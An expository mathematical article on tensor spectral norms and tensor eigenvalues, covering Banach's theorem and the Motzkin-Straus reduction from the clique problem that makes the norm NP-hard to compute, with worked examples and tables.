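# NP-hardness of tensor spectral norms and tensor eigenvalues

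## What is a tensor's spectral norm, and why does bounding a polynomial map come down to it?

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and the number of indices is its order. A vector has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and an array with entries t_ijk has order 3. The spectral norm of a tensor is the largest absolute value that can result from multiplying the array along every index by a vector of length 1. Physicists use it to measure how entangled a quantum state is, and in data analysis it determines how well a single product of vectors can approximate a table of data. Ordinary mathematical software routinely computes it for matrices, but computing it for tensors of order 3 or higher is NP-hard, which is the standard evidence that no fast algorithm works on every input.

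The spectral norm also gives the largest size a polynomial map's output can reach on inputs of length at most 1, provided all the map's terms have the same degree. For a quadratic polynomial with one output, this maximum is the spectral norm of a matrix. For a cubic polynomial with one output, or a map with several quadratic outputs, it is the spectral norm of a tensor of order 3.

### From matrices to tensors

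A matrix A with entries a_ij defines a function of two vectors, f(u, v) = uᵀAv, the sum of all the products a_ij u_i v_j. The function is linear in u when v stays fixed and linear in v when u stays fixed, so mathematicians call it a bilinear form. The matrix and the form carry the same information, since a_ij is the value of f at the i-th and j-th coordinate vectors. The spectral norm of A is

‖A‖ = the maximum of |uᵀAv| over all vectors u and v of length 1.

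For a fixed unit vector v, the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀAv points along Av, and the maximum is the length of Av. So ‖A‖ is also the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, which is its largest singular value. Its square is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which can be found in polynomial time.

Now let A be symmetric (a_ij = a_ji) and use the same vector in both places. The result, xᵀAx, is a quadratic form, a polynomial whose terms all have degree 2. The largest value of |xᵀAx| over unit vectors x is still ‖A‖. This is because the singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues (Friedland 2011, *Best rank one approximation of real symmetric tensors can be chosen symmetric*), so a unit eigenvector for the eigenvalue of largest absolute value gives |xᵀAx| = ‖A‖. This can fail when A is not symmetric. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) has spectral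 norm 1, yet xᵀAx = x₁x₂ − x₂x₁ is zero for every x.

A tensor of order 3 works the same way with one more vector. Hillar and Lim (2013), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, identify the array t_ijk with the trilinear function T(u, v, w), the sum of all t_ijk u_i v_j w_k. A tensor of order d gives a multilinear form, a function of d vectors that is linear in each, and its spectral norm, in the definition that Friedland and Lim (2014), in *Nuclear Norm of Higher-Order Tensors*, use, is

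‖T‖ = the maximum of |T(u₁, …, u_d)| over all choices of d vectors of length 1.

The maximum always exists, because the form is continuous and the unit vectors make up a closed and bounded set.

If we fix the third vector w of an order-3 tensor, we get a matrix M_w, the sum of the tensor's slices weighted by the coordinates of w, and its norm is easy to compute. The tensor's norm is the largest ‖M_w‖ over all unit vectors w. The matrix method breaks down in the search over w, because ‖M_w‖ is a convex function of w, and a convex function on a sphere can have many separate peaks. Examining one peak doesn't reveal whether another is higher.

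### Homogeneous forms and the unit ball

A homogeneous form of degree d is a polynomial whose terms all have degree d, such as x₁x₂x₃ or x₁³ − 5x₁x₂². Multiplying the input by a number t multiplies the value by t^d. So for any nonzero x,

p(x) = ‖x‖^d · p(x/‖x‖).

The factor ‖x‖^d is at most 1 inside the unit ball, so moving x outwards to the sphere never makes |p(x)| smaller. The maximum of |p| over the ball therefore lies on the sphere. If that maximum is N, the maximum over a ball of radius R is R^d · N, so doubling the radius multiplies the maximum of a cubic form by eight.

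A polynomial with terms of several degrees splits into one form for each degree. The sum of the forms' maxima bounds the whole polynomial, but usually not tightly, because the forms tend to peak at different points.

Every form of degree d comes from exactly one symmetric tensor of order d, meaning a tensor whose entries stay the same when their indices are reordered. Splitting each monomial's coefficient evenly among the index orders that produce it gives the tensor's entries. A monomial with exponents j₁, …, j_n arises from d!/(j₁!⋯j_n!) orders (Friedland and Wang, 2018, *Spectral norm of a symmetric tensor and its computation*). For example, x₁²x₂ arises from three orders (112, 121 and 211), so a coefficient of 1 becomes three entries of 1/3.

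### Banach's theorem

The tensor's spectral norm allows d different vectors, while the polynomial allows only one vector, repeated d times, so the norm could seemingly be much larger. For order 3, T(u, v, w) equals the sum of abc · p(au + bv + cw) over the eight choices of signs a, b, c = ±1, divided by 48, where p(x) = T(x, x, x). Each vector au + bv + cw has length at most 3, so each term is at most 27 times the maximum of |p|, and the identity shows only that the norm is at most 8 · 27/48 = 4.5 times the polynomial's maximum.

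Stefan Banach proved in 1938 that the true factor is 1. For a symmetric tensor of any order,

the maximum of |T(u₁, …, u_d)| over unit vectors = the maximum of |T(x, …, x)| over unit vectors.

Friedland and Wang note that mathematicians and physicists have since rediscovered the result several times. Friedland proves it by reducing the problem to vectors in the plane. A short argument using only symmetric matrices also proves it.

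Let N be the spectral norm, and consider all lists of d unit vectors at which |T| equals N. Fix a vector v from one of these lists, and choose from among them a list x₁, …, x_d that maximizes the sum of the inner products ⟨x_i, v⟩. Flipping the sign of a vector doesn't change |T|, so no inner product in the chosen list is negative. The list containing v, with signs flipped where needed, has a sum of at least 1, so at least one inner product in the chosen list is positive, say ⟨x₁, v⟩.

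Suppose x₂ differs from x₁. Fixing the remaining d − 2 vectors leaves a symmetric matrix A with norm N and x₁ᵀAx₂ = ±N. Since A stretches no unit vector beyond length N, we have Ax₂ = ±N x₁ and Ax₁ = ±N x₂, with the same sign in both. Adding the two equations shows that x₁ + x₂ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ±N. We can therefore replace both x₁ and x₂ with the unit vector w along x₁ + x₂, and |T| still equals N. This replacement increases the sum of inner products, because x₁ and x₂ contributed ⟨x₁ + x₂, v⟩, while two copies of w contribute 2/‖x₁ + x₂‖ times as much, and ‖x₁ + x₂‖ < 2 for two different unit vectors. That contradicts the choice of the list, so all d vectors are equal.

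By the theorem, some repeated vector reaches the maximum, but vectors that differ from one another can reach it too. Friedland and Lim study the order-3 tensor of the form (3x₁²x₂ − x₂³)/2 in two variables. At three unit vectors in the plane with angles α, β and γ, its value is ½ sin(α + β + γ), so the norm is ½, and any three angles that add up to 90° reach it, including three equal angles of 30°. They also show that this tensor's norm rises from 1/2 to 1/√2 if the vectors may have complex coordinates, whereas a real matrix has the same norm either way. For polynomial maps with real inputs, only the real norm is relevant.

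### A worked example: x₁x₂x₃

The monomial x₁x₂x₃ arises from six index orders, so its symmetric tensor has the entry 1/6 in the six positions where the indices are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and 0 in the other 21. By Banach's theorem its norm is the largest value of |x₁x₂x₃| on the unit sphere. The squares x₁², x₂² and x₃² add up to 1, so their geometric mean is at most their average, 1/3. Hence x₁²x₂²x₃² is at most 1/27, and

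|x₁x₂x₃| ≤ 1/√27 = 1/(3√3) ≈ 0.192,

with equality when all three coordinates are 1/√3.

The slices give the same number. Fixing the third vector at (1, 1, 1)/√3 leaves the 3×3 matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1/(6√3) everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 2/(6√3) = 1/(3√3).

Tensors that give the same polynomial can have different spectral norms. For example, the tensor with a 1 in position (1, 2, 3) and zeros elsewhere gives x₁x₂x₃ when all three vectors are the same. Its spectral norm is 1, reached at the three coordinate vectors, which is more than five times the maximum of x₁x₂x₃ on the unit sphere. Symmetrising a tensor never raises its spectral norm and may lower it considerably, so to get the exact maximum of a polynomial, one has to symmetrise first.

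### Maps with several outputs

Let B be a quadratic map from n inputs to m outputs. Its k-th output is xᵀB_k x, where B_k is a symmetric n×n matrix. Stacking these matrices gives an m×n×n array b_kij, a tensor of order 3 that is symmetric in the input indices i and j but generally not in the output index k. B(x, x) denotes the vector of outputs.

The claim is that the largest length of B(x, x) over unit vectors x equals the spectral norm of this array. The proof goes slice by slice:

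1. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with a unit vector. So the largest output length is the maximum of y·B(x, x) over unit vectors x and y.
2. Fix an output direction y. Then y·B(x, x) = xᵀB_y x, where B_y = y₁B₁ + … + y_m B_m. As a sum of symmetric matrices, B_y is symmetric.
3. For a symmetric matrix one repeated vector suffices: the maximum of |xᵀB_y x| over unit x equals the maximum of |uᵀB_y v| over unit u and v.
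4. Take the maximum over y on both sides. On the left stands the largest output length. On the right stands the maximum of |y·B(u, v)| over three separate unit vectors, which is the spectral norm.

If the matrices B_k are not symmetric, step 3 fails, and the spectral norm of the array may be larger than the largest output. Replacing each B_k with the average of itself and its transpose fixes this without changing the map.

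The argument also works for maps of degree three and higher. Fixing y then leaves a symmetric tensor of order three or more, and Banach's theorem replaces the matrix fact in step 3. For a map F of any degree p, the largest value of ‖F(x)‖/‖x‖^p is the spectral norm of a tensor of order p + 1 that is symmetric in its last p indices (Friedland, 2021, *Upper bounds for the spectral norm of symmetric tensors*).

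The map that sends x to (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂) is a quick check. Its array has entries 1/2 where that of x₁x₂x₃ has 1/6, so its norm should be three times as large, 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. To compute the norm directly, take a unit vector x and let s_i = x_i². The squared output length is s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃, which is at most (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)²/3 = 1/3, with equality when the s_i are equal, so the norm is 1/√3.

| Polynomial map | Tensor | Order |
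|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form, one output | symmetric n×n matrix | 2 |
| Cubic form, one output | symmetric n×n×n array | 3 |
| Quadratic map, m outputs | m×n×n array, symmetric in the inputs | 3 |
| Quartic form, one output | symmetric n×n×n×n array | 4 |
| Cubic map, m outputs | m×n×n×n array, symmetric in the inputs | 4 |

Only the first row is a matrix problem. Giving a quadratic map more than one output raises the order by one, as does raising the degree by one. The rows are also related, because the squared length of B(x, x) is a quartic form in x whose maximum on the sphere is the square of the order-3 array's norm. Polynomial neural networks, including those built from bilinear layers (which multiply two linear functions of the input entry by entry), compute maps of these kinds, so finding their largest possible output over a ball of inputs is a problem about these norms.

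### What "hard to compute" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. Hillar and Lim take all inputs to be rational numbers and measure size as the number of bits needed to write them down. For a symmetric order-3 tensor in 100 variables, this counts the bits of all 100 · 101 · 102/6 = 171,700 independent entries. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size, and P is the class of yes/no problems that such algorithms solve.

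A decision problem has a yes/no answer, whereas the spectral norm is a number, which can be irrational even when the tensor's entries are rational. For example, the tensor of x₁x₂x₃ has norm 1/(3√3). The usual decision problem therefore asks whether ‖T‖ ≥ α for a given tensor T and rational number α. For x₁x₂x₃ the answer is yes at α = 0.19 and no at α = 0.2. These answers are enough to approximate the norm closely, because each one can halve the interval in which it lies, and twenty shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* that the more obvious question, whether some choice of unit vectors reaches the norm, is useless because the answer is always yes.

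**NP** is the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The certificate is such a colouring, and checking it means looking at each edge once, though finding one may be far harder.

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would give a fast algorithm for X. A problem is **NP-hard** if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove a problem NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it, such as three-colouring or finding a large clique in a graph. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would show that P = NP, which few researchers believe.

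An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but it need not be in NP itself. For the threshold question, the natural certificate would be a list of vectors at which |T| is at least α. But the vectors' coordinates may be irrational, and Hillar and Lim regarded even rough bounds on the number of digits such certificates need as out of reach for the kinds of tensor problem they studied.

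**coNP** is the mirror image of NP: here every no has a short certificate. "Does this graph have no three-colouring?" belongs to it, since a colouring settles a no. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. The distinction is important for norms because the two directions of a bound are so unequal. To show that a norm is at least 0.19, one vector suffices. To show that it is below 0.2, one has to rule out every vector. If the threshold question is NP-hard, the opposite question, whether the norm is below α, is coNP-hard. In that case, unless NP = coNP, no system of short and quickly checkable proofs covers all the true upper bounds. (This step needs reductions in the strict sense above, one instance to one instance with the same answer. Hillar and Lim allow a looser kind, which may use the answers to several instances, and under it a question and its negation are equally hard.)

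Finally, a problem that is hard to solve exactly may still be easy to solve approximately. To split the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them is NP-hard, but an algorithm by Goemans and Williamson from 1995 finds, in polynomial time, a split with at least 0.878 times the best number. For the spectral norm, Hillar and Lim count an algorithm as an approximation to within ε if it always returns a lower bound that is at least 1 − ε times the true norm. Two grades of success have names:

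- A **polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS)** achieves every fixed ε > 0 in time polynomial in the input size. The power may depend on ε, so a running time of n^(1/ε) qualifies, although with n = 100 and ε = 0.01 that is 10²⁰⁰ steps.
- A **fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS)** runs in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. A running time of n²/ε qualifies, and for the same n and ε it comes to a million steps.

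Matrices do better than either grade. The running time for matrices grows polynomially with the number of correct digits, that is, with log(1/ε), so each further digit takes little extra computation.

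## What are the eigenvalues and singular values of a tensor?

The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix A are the values that the form xᵀAx takes at its stationary points on the unit sphere. At a stationary point, a small step in any direction along the sphere leaves the value unchanged to first order, so peaks, valleys and saddles are all stationary points. In 2005 Lek-Heng Lim (of Hillar and Lim) and Liqun Qi independently used this fact to define eigenvalues for tensors. The largest eigenvalue still gives the spectral norm, but tensor eigenvalues lack many of the properties that make matrix eigenvalues useful.

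### Eigenvalues: one vector on one sphere

Take a symmetric order-3 tensor T with its cubic form p(x) = T(x, x, x), and write T(x, x, ·) for the vector whose k-th coordinate is the sum of t_ijk x_i x_j over all i and j. The gradient of p at x is 3T(x, x, ·). At a stationary point on the sphere, the gradient has no component along the sphere, so it must be a multiple of x. Dropping the factor 3 gives the defining equations:

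T(x, x, ·) = λx, with ‖x‖ = 1.

In two variables they read

- t₁₁₁x₁² + 2t₁₁₂x₁x₂ + t₁₂₂x₂² = λx₁
- t₁₁₂x₁² + 2t₁₂₂x₁x₂ + t₂₂₂x₂² = λx₂
- x₁² + x₂² = 1.

A solution x is an ℓ²-eigenvector and λ is its ℓ²-eigenvalue. Taking the inner product of the first equation with x gives λ = T(x, x, x), so the eigenvalue is the value of the form at the stationary point. For order d, the only change to the first equation is that T takes d − 1 copies of x.

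On the sphere, |p| attains its maximum at a stationary point, and by Banach's theorem this maximum is the spectral norm. So the spectral norm of a symmetric tensor is its largest ℓ²-eigenvalue in absolute value.

Qi (2005), in *Eigenvalues of a real supersymmetric tensor*, instead wanted to use eigenvalues to test whether a form of even degree is positive at every nonzero x, which engineers need to know when they study the stability of control systems. The form is positive exactly when its smallest ℓ²-eigenvalue is positive, because that eigenvalue is the form's minimum on the unit sphere.

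### Singular values: one vector for each index

For a tensor that need not be symmetric, Lim (2005), in *Singular Values and Eigenvalues of Tensors*, applies the same reasoning to T(u, v, w), with each of the three vectors on its own unit sphere. For fixed v and w, the gradient in u is T(·, v, w), which must be a multiple of u. The same holds for v and w:

- T(·, v, w) = σu
- T(u, ·, w) = σv
- T(u, v, ·) = σw.

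The multiplier is the same in all three equations, because taking the inner product of each equation with the vector on its right-hand side gives σ = T(u, v, w). We call σ a singular value of T. For a matrix, the equations reduce to Av = σu and Aᵀu = σv. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, whether or not the tensor is symmetric.

Singular values also describe the best approximation of T by a single product of vectors. Subtracting σu_i v_j w_k from each entry t_ijk leaves an array whose squared entries add up to ‖T‖_F² − 2σT(u, v, w) + σ², where ‖T‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of T. This sum is smallest when σ = T(u, v, w), where it equals ‖T‖_F² − T(u, v, w)². The closest product therefore comes from a triple that reaches the spectral norm, and every other singular triple with σ ≠ 0 is a stationary point of the distance.

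For a quadratic map B with several outputs, the relevant triples have the form (y, x, x), with y in the output space. The equations become

B(x, x) = σy and B_y x = σx,

where B_y is the sum of the output matrices B_k with weights y_k. The input x is then an eigenvector of a matrix that depends on x itself, because the weights are the coordinates of the output direction that x produces. This dependence is what turns an ordinary eigenvalue problem into a tensor problem.

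### The choice of sphere

For matrices, any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For order 3, T(tx, tx, ·) = t²λx = (tλ)(tx), so scaling the vector by t also scales λ by t. For order d, the factor is t^(d−2). The definition therefore needs the condition ‖x‖ = 1, and only the eigenvalue 0 is independent of it.

If a tensor's order d is odd, scaling x by −1 turns the eigenpair (λ, x) into (−λ, −x), so the eigenvalues come in pairs ±λ. Mathematicians usually count each pair once.

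Replacing the Euclidean sphere with the ℓ³ sphere, |x₁|³ + … + |x_n|³ = 1, restores scale invariance. The condition becomes T(x, x, ·)_k = λ|x_k|x_k. Both sides are quadratic in x, so multiplying x by a positive number does not change λ. The absolute values are awkward for algebra, and Hillar and Lim define ℓ³-eigenvalues without them, by T(x, x, ·)_k = λx_k². That version comes from the surface x₁³ + … + x_n³ = 1, which is unbounded, so a form need not have a maximum on it. For example, on the curve x³ + y³ = 1, the form x³ − y³ equals 2x³ − 1, which has no upper bound. The Euclidean sphere is bounded and defined by a polynomial equation, but its eigenvalue condition is not scale invariant.

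For a tensor of even order d, the corresponding equations have λx_k^(d−1) on the right. Qi calls λ an H-eigenvalue if both it and its eigenvector are real, and calls the real ℓ²-eigenvalues Z-eigenvalues. In some ways, H-eigenvalues behave more like matrix eigenvalues than Z-eigenvalues do. For example, the H-eigenvalues of a diagonal tensor are its diagonal entries, which is not true of its Z-eigenvalues.

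Only the ℓ²-eigenvalues stay the same when the coordinates are rotated. For x³ + y³, the ℓ³ equations are x² = λx² and y² = λy², so the only eigenvalue is 1. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the form into (s³ + 3st²)/√2, whose ℓ³-eigenvalues are 1/√2 and √2. Since rotations preserve the Euclidean ball, ℓ²-eigenvalues are the right ones for finding the largest output of a polynomial map on that ball.

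### The example x³ + y³

The symmetric tensor of p = x³ + y³ has t₁₁₁ = t₂₂₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The ℓ² equations are

x² = λx, y² = λy, x² + y² = 1.

Each coordinate is either 0 or λ. Both cannot be 0, which leaves three cases:

- If y = 0, then x = λ and λ² = 1, which gives the eigenvector (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1.
- If x = 0, the same steps give (0, 1) with eigenvalue 1.
- If x = y = λ, then 2λ² = 1, which gives (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

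The negatives of these vectors have the negatives of these eigenvalues. The spectral norm is 1.

On the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), p falls from 1 to 0.707 at the midpoint, (1, 1)/√2, and then rises back to 1. This eigenvector is a local minimum of p on the circle, between two local maxima.

On the unit sphere, a quadratic form never has peaks of different heights. Let x and e be unit eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ < μ. Turning x towards e by an angle φ gives the value λcos²φ + μsin²φ, which is more than λ for any small nonzero φ. So a local search can keep climbing from any point below the maximum. The cubic x³ + 0.9y³, however, has a peak of height 1 at (1, 0) and another of height 0.9 at (0, 1) on the unit circle, and a local search that starts near the lower peak stays there.

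The same tensor has more singular triples than eigenvectors. Its multilinear form is u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂, and the singular value equations imply that the three vectors agree in every coordinate up to sign. Each eigenvector x gives the triple (x, x, x). Up to sign changes, there are three more triples, which consist of one copy of (1, 1)/√2 and two copies of (1, −1)/√2 in any order. Each has singular value 1/√2, and (1, −1)/√2 is not an eigenvector.

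### How many eigenvalues there are

An n×n matrix has n eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity over the complex numbers. Cartwright and Sturmfels (2010), in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor*, prove that a generic tensor of order d in n variables has

((d − 1)ⁿ − 1)/(d − 2)

of them, where "generic" excludes only a negligible set of exceptional tensors. The formula is the sum 1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1), which equals n when d = 2. For order 3 it is 2ⁿ − 1.

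The order-3 count follows from Bézout's theorem, which gives the number of common solutions of several polynomial equations. The n equations T(x, x, ·) = λx have n + 1 unknowns (λ and the n coordinates of x), and every term has degree 2. If we treat proportional solutions as the same, n such equations have 2ⁿ complex solutions in general. One of these is x = 0 with λ = 1, which is not an eigenvector, so 2ⁿ − 1 eigenvectors remain.

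The sum of n cubes, x₁³ + … + x_n³, reaches this number with real eigenvectors alone. Each coordinate is again 0 or λ, so every nonempty set of k coordinates gives one eigenvector, with entries 1/√k in those positions and 0 elsewhere, and its eigenvalue is λ = 1/√k. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion eigenvectors.

The eigenvalues of an n × n matrix are the roots of a polynomial of degree n. Tensors also have a characteristic polynomial, but for a generic order-3 tensor its degree in λ² is 2ⁿ − 1, so writing it down takes exponential time. A large number of eigenvalues doesn't by itself make the spectral norm hard to compute. For example, on the unit sphere Σ|x_i|³ ≤ Σx_i² = 1, so the tensor of x_1³ + … + x_n³ has spectral norm 1, however many eigenvectors it has.

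A real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, but a real symmetric tensor can have complex ones. For example, the cubic form x³ + xy² = x(x² + y²) equals x on the unit circle, where its only stationary points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The form therefore has one real eigenvector up to sign. The other two of the three eigenvectors in the count are multiples of (1, i) and (1, −i).

How many are real on average? Breiding (2017), in *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Symmetric Tensor are Real?*, derives an exact formula for symmetric tensors with Gaussian random entries, drawn from a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. For order 3 it gives these values:

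| Variables n | Eigenvalues of an n×n matrix | Eigenvalues of a generic order-3 tensor | Average number real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.65 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5.28 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 9.4 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 15.75 | 51% |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 25.44 | 40% |
| 7 | 7 | 127 | 40.1 | 32% |

As n grows, the share of eigenvalues that are real shrinks, but their number still grows exponentially. For large n, a symmetric Gaussian tensor has on average about √(8n/π) times the square root of the full count, by a formula of Auffinger and colleagues that Breiding cites. At n = 100, that is roughly 10¹⁶ real eigenvalues out of about 10³⁰. Gaussian tensors without symmetry have fewer, about the square root of the full count.

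These are averages, and individual tensors can differ widely. Abo, Seigal and Sturmfels (2015) conjectured in *Eigenconfigurations of Tensors* that for every order and every number of variables, some generic symmetric tensor has only real eigenvectors. They proved it for three variables, and Kozhasov (2017) proved it in general in *On fully real eigenconfigurations of tensors*.

A tensor can also have many singular triples. A 3×2 matrix has two singular values, while *A Geometric Perspective on the Singular Value Decomposition* (2015) gives an example of a 3×3×2 tensor with 15 singular triples, nine of them real.

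### What no longer works

**Eigenvectors need not be orthogonal.** If a symmetric matrix A has eigenvectors x and y with different eigenvalues λ and μ, then yᵀAx equals both λ(x·y) and μ(x·y), so x·y must be 0. For a symmetric order-3 tensor, the same calculation gives λ(x·y) = T(x, x, y) and μ(x·y) = T(x, y, y). These two values can differ, so x·y need not be 0. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have different eigenvalues and are 45° apart.

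**The eigenpairs of a symmetric tensor need not sum to the tensor.** A symmetric matrix is the sum of the terms λxxᵀ over an orthonormal set of its eigenvectors. For x³ + y³, summing the corresponding terms λ(v·(x, y))³ over the three eigenvectors v gives x³ + y³ + ¼(x + y)³. Leaving out the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 gives the correct sum, but few symmetric tensors can be written as such a sum over orthonormal vectors. A set of n orthonormal vectors with n weights has n(n + 1)/2 free parameters. For n = 100 that is 5,050, while a symmetric n × n × n tensor has 171,700 independent entries.

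The real eigenpairs may not determine the tensor, even up to rotation. For every c strictly between 0 and ½, the form x³ + 3cxy² has (1, 0) as its only real eigenvector up to sign, with eigenvalue 1, but no rotation turns one of these forms into another.

**Eigenpairs of a tensor cannot be removed one at a time.** Subtracting λxxᵀ from a symmetric matrix sets one eigenvalue to zero and leaves the other eigenpairs unchanged, so one can find the largest eigenpair, subtract it and repeat. Subtracting x³ from x³ + y³ leaves y³, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the subtraction also removes the eigenvalue 1/√2.

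Subtracting an eigenvector's term usually has a worse result. For any cubic form in two variables, we can rotate the axes so that one of its eigenvectors is (1, 0). The x²y coefficient is then 0, because it equals the slope of the form along the unit circle at (1, 0). So the form is λx³ + 3cxy² + ey³, and subtracting λx³ leaves y²(3cx + ey). If c = 0, the remainder is a single cube, and the original was a sum of two cubes in perpendicular directions.

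If c is not 0, the remainder has rank 3, by Hillar and Lim's criterion. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of products of vectors that add up to it. For example, subtracting the eigenpair at (1, 1)/√2 from x³ + y³ leaves ¾(x + y)(x − y)², which raises the rank from 2 to 3. For a matrix, subtracting an eigenpair with a nonzero eigenvalue always lowers the rank by one.

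## Why is the spectral norm NP-hard to compute?

A reduction from the clique problem gives evidence that no fast method computes the spectral norm of every tensor. Local search can stop at a local maximum below the global one, and subtracting eigenpairs can make a tensor more complicated, but these failures don't rule out a better method.

A clique in a graph G is a set of vertices where an edge joins every two vertices, and the clique number ω(G) is the size of the largest clique. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether ω(G) ≥ l, for a given graph G and number l, is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP). A polynomial-time algorithm can turn any graph G into a tensor whose spectral norm determines ω(G), so computing the norm is also NP-hard.

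The reduction was developed over almost fifty years. In 1965, Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published a formula for ω(G) in terms of the maximum of a quadratic polynomial. In *Random walk in a simplex and quadratic optimization over convex polytopes* (2003), Nesterov used this formula to show that maximizing a cubic or quartic form over the Euclidean ball is NP-hard. A 2010 proof by Simai He, Zhening Li and Shuzhong Zhang connects forms in one repeated vector with forms in several vectors. Hillar and Lim used the 2003 and 2010 results to prove that the spectral norm of order-3 tensors is NP-hard, first for general tensors and then for symmetric ones.

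### The theorem of Motzkin and Straus

Give each vertex i a weight x_i that is at least 0, and let the weights add up to 1. The set of all such weightings is called the simplex. The theorem is

1 − 1/ω(G) = 2 · max Σ x_i x_j,

where the sum runs over the edges {i, j} of G and the maximum over the simplex.

One half of the proof shows that the maximum is at least 1 − 1/ω. We give weight 1/ω to each vertex of a largest clique and 0 to every other vertex. The clique has ω(ω − 1)/2 edges, and each contributes 1/ω² to the sum. Twice the sum is (ω − 1)/ω = 1 − 1/ω.

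*Lecture 4* (Guo, 2016) gives a short argument for the other half. Among all weightings that reach the maximum, take one with the fewest positive weights. Suppose that two vertices i and j both have positive weight but are not neighbours. Keep x_i + x_j fixed and move weight from one to the other. The sum has no x_i x_j term, so it changes linearly with the amount moved, and there is a direction in which it doesn't fall. We can move weight in that direction until one of the two weights is 0. The new weighting also reaches the maximum but has fewer positive weights, which contradicts the choice.

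So the vertices with positive weight form a clique, say of size k. Since every two of them are neighbours, twice the sum equals

(Σ x_i)² − Σ x_i² = 1 − Σ x_i².

If k numbers add up to 1, their squares add up to at least 1/k. Twice the sum of their pairwise products is therefore at most 1 − 1/k, which is at most 1 − 1/ω.

For a general graph, the same expansion gives

2 Σ over edges x_i x_j = 1 − Σ x_i² − 2 Σ over non-edges x_i x_j.

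Spreading the weight over more vertices makes Σ x_i² smaller, but it adds a penalty for every pair of those vertices not joined by an edge. Every pair in a clique is joined by an edge, so the weight can spread over a large clique without any penalty.

Motzkin and Straus used their formula to give a new proof of Pál Turán's theorem on the number of edges in a graph. Putting weight 1/v on each vertex of a graph with v vertices and e edges gives 2e/v² ≤ 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. A graph with no clique larger than r therefore has at most (1 − 1/r)v²/2 edges.

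Equal weights on a largest clique always reach the maximum, but other weightings may reach it too. Monique Laurent and Luis Felipe Vargas characterized all of them for the equivalent problem about stable sets, which are sets of vertices that contain no edge, and *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Copositive Matrices via Recursive Identities* (2026) gives a new derivation. In terms of cliques, a weighting reaches the maximum exactly when its positive weights fall on ω(G) groups of vertices with these properties:

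- each group has total weight 1/ω(G)
- no two vertices in the same group are neighbours
- every two vertices from different groups are neighbours.

Picking one vertex from each group gives a largest clique, so an algorithm that found an exact maximizer would find the clique as well as its size.

### From weights to unit vectors

The squared coordinates of a unit vector are nonnegative and add up to 1, just like the weights. Substituting x_i = u_i² turns the simplex into the unit sphere and the theorem into

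1 − 1/ω(G) = the maximum of 2 Σ u_i² u_j² over unit vectors u.

The polynomial is now a quartic form. Each monomial u_i²u_j² arises from six index orders, so the symmetric order-4 tensor of the form has entries 1/3 and 0. By Banach's theorem, its spectral norm is 1 − 1/ω(G). This norm is at least 1 − 1/l exactly when G has a clique of size l, so deciding whether the spectral norm of a symmetric order-4 tensor reaches a given threshold is NP-hard.

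For order 3, write 2u_i²u_j² as the square of √2·u_iu_j. The quartic form is then the squared length of E(u), where E is the quadratic map with one output √2·u_iu_j for each edge. (A bilinear layer with one hidden unit per edge can compute E.) The array of E has one slice for each edge, with 1/√2 in positions (i, j) and (j, i) and zeros elsewhere. The slices are symmetric, so the spectral norm of the array equals the largest output length:

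‖E‖ = √(1 − 1/ω(G)).

Take as an example a triangle on the vertices 1, 2 and 3, with a fourth vertex attached to vertex 3 by one extra edge. The map is

E(u) = √2 · (u₁u₂, u₁u₃, u₂u₃, u₃u₄).

The largest clique is the triangle, so the norm should be √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. At u = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, three outputs are √2/3 and the last is 0, so the squared length is 3 · 2/9 = 2/3. We can check directly that no unit vector does better. With s_i = u_i², the squared length is 2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄). Adding s₄ to s₁ and setting s₄ to 0 changes this by 2s₂s₄, which is never negative, so we may assume that s₄ = 0. The expression is then twice the squared length of the map (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂). That squared length is at most 1/3, so the expression is at most 2/3.

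Adding or removing edges changes the norm only if the clique number changes:

| Edges | ω(G) | Norm of E | A unit vector that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 23, 34 | 2 | √(1/2) ≈ 0.707 | (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 |
| 12, 13, 23, 34 | 3 | √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 | (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 |
| 12, 13, 14, 23, 34 | 3 | √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 | (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 |
| all six | 4 | √(3/4) ≈ 0.866 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 |

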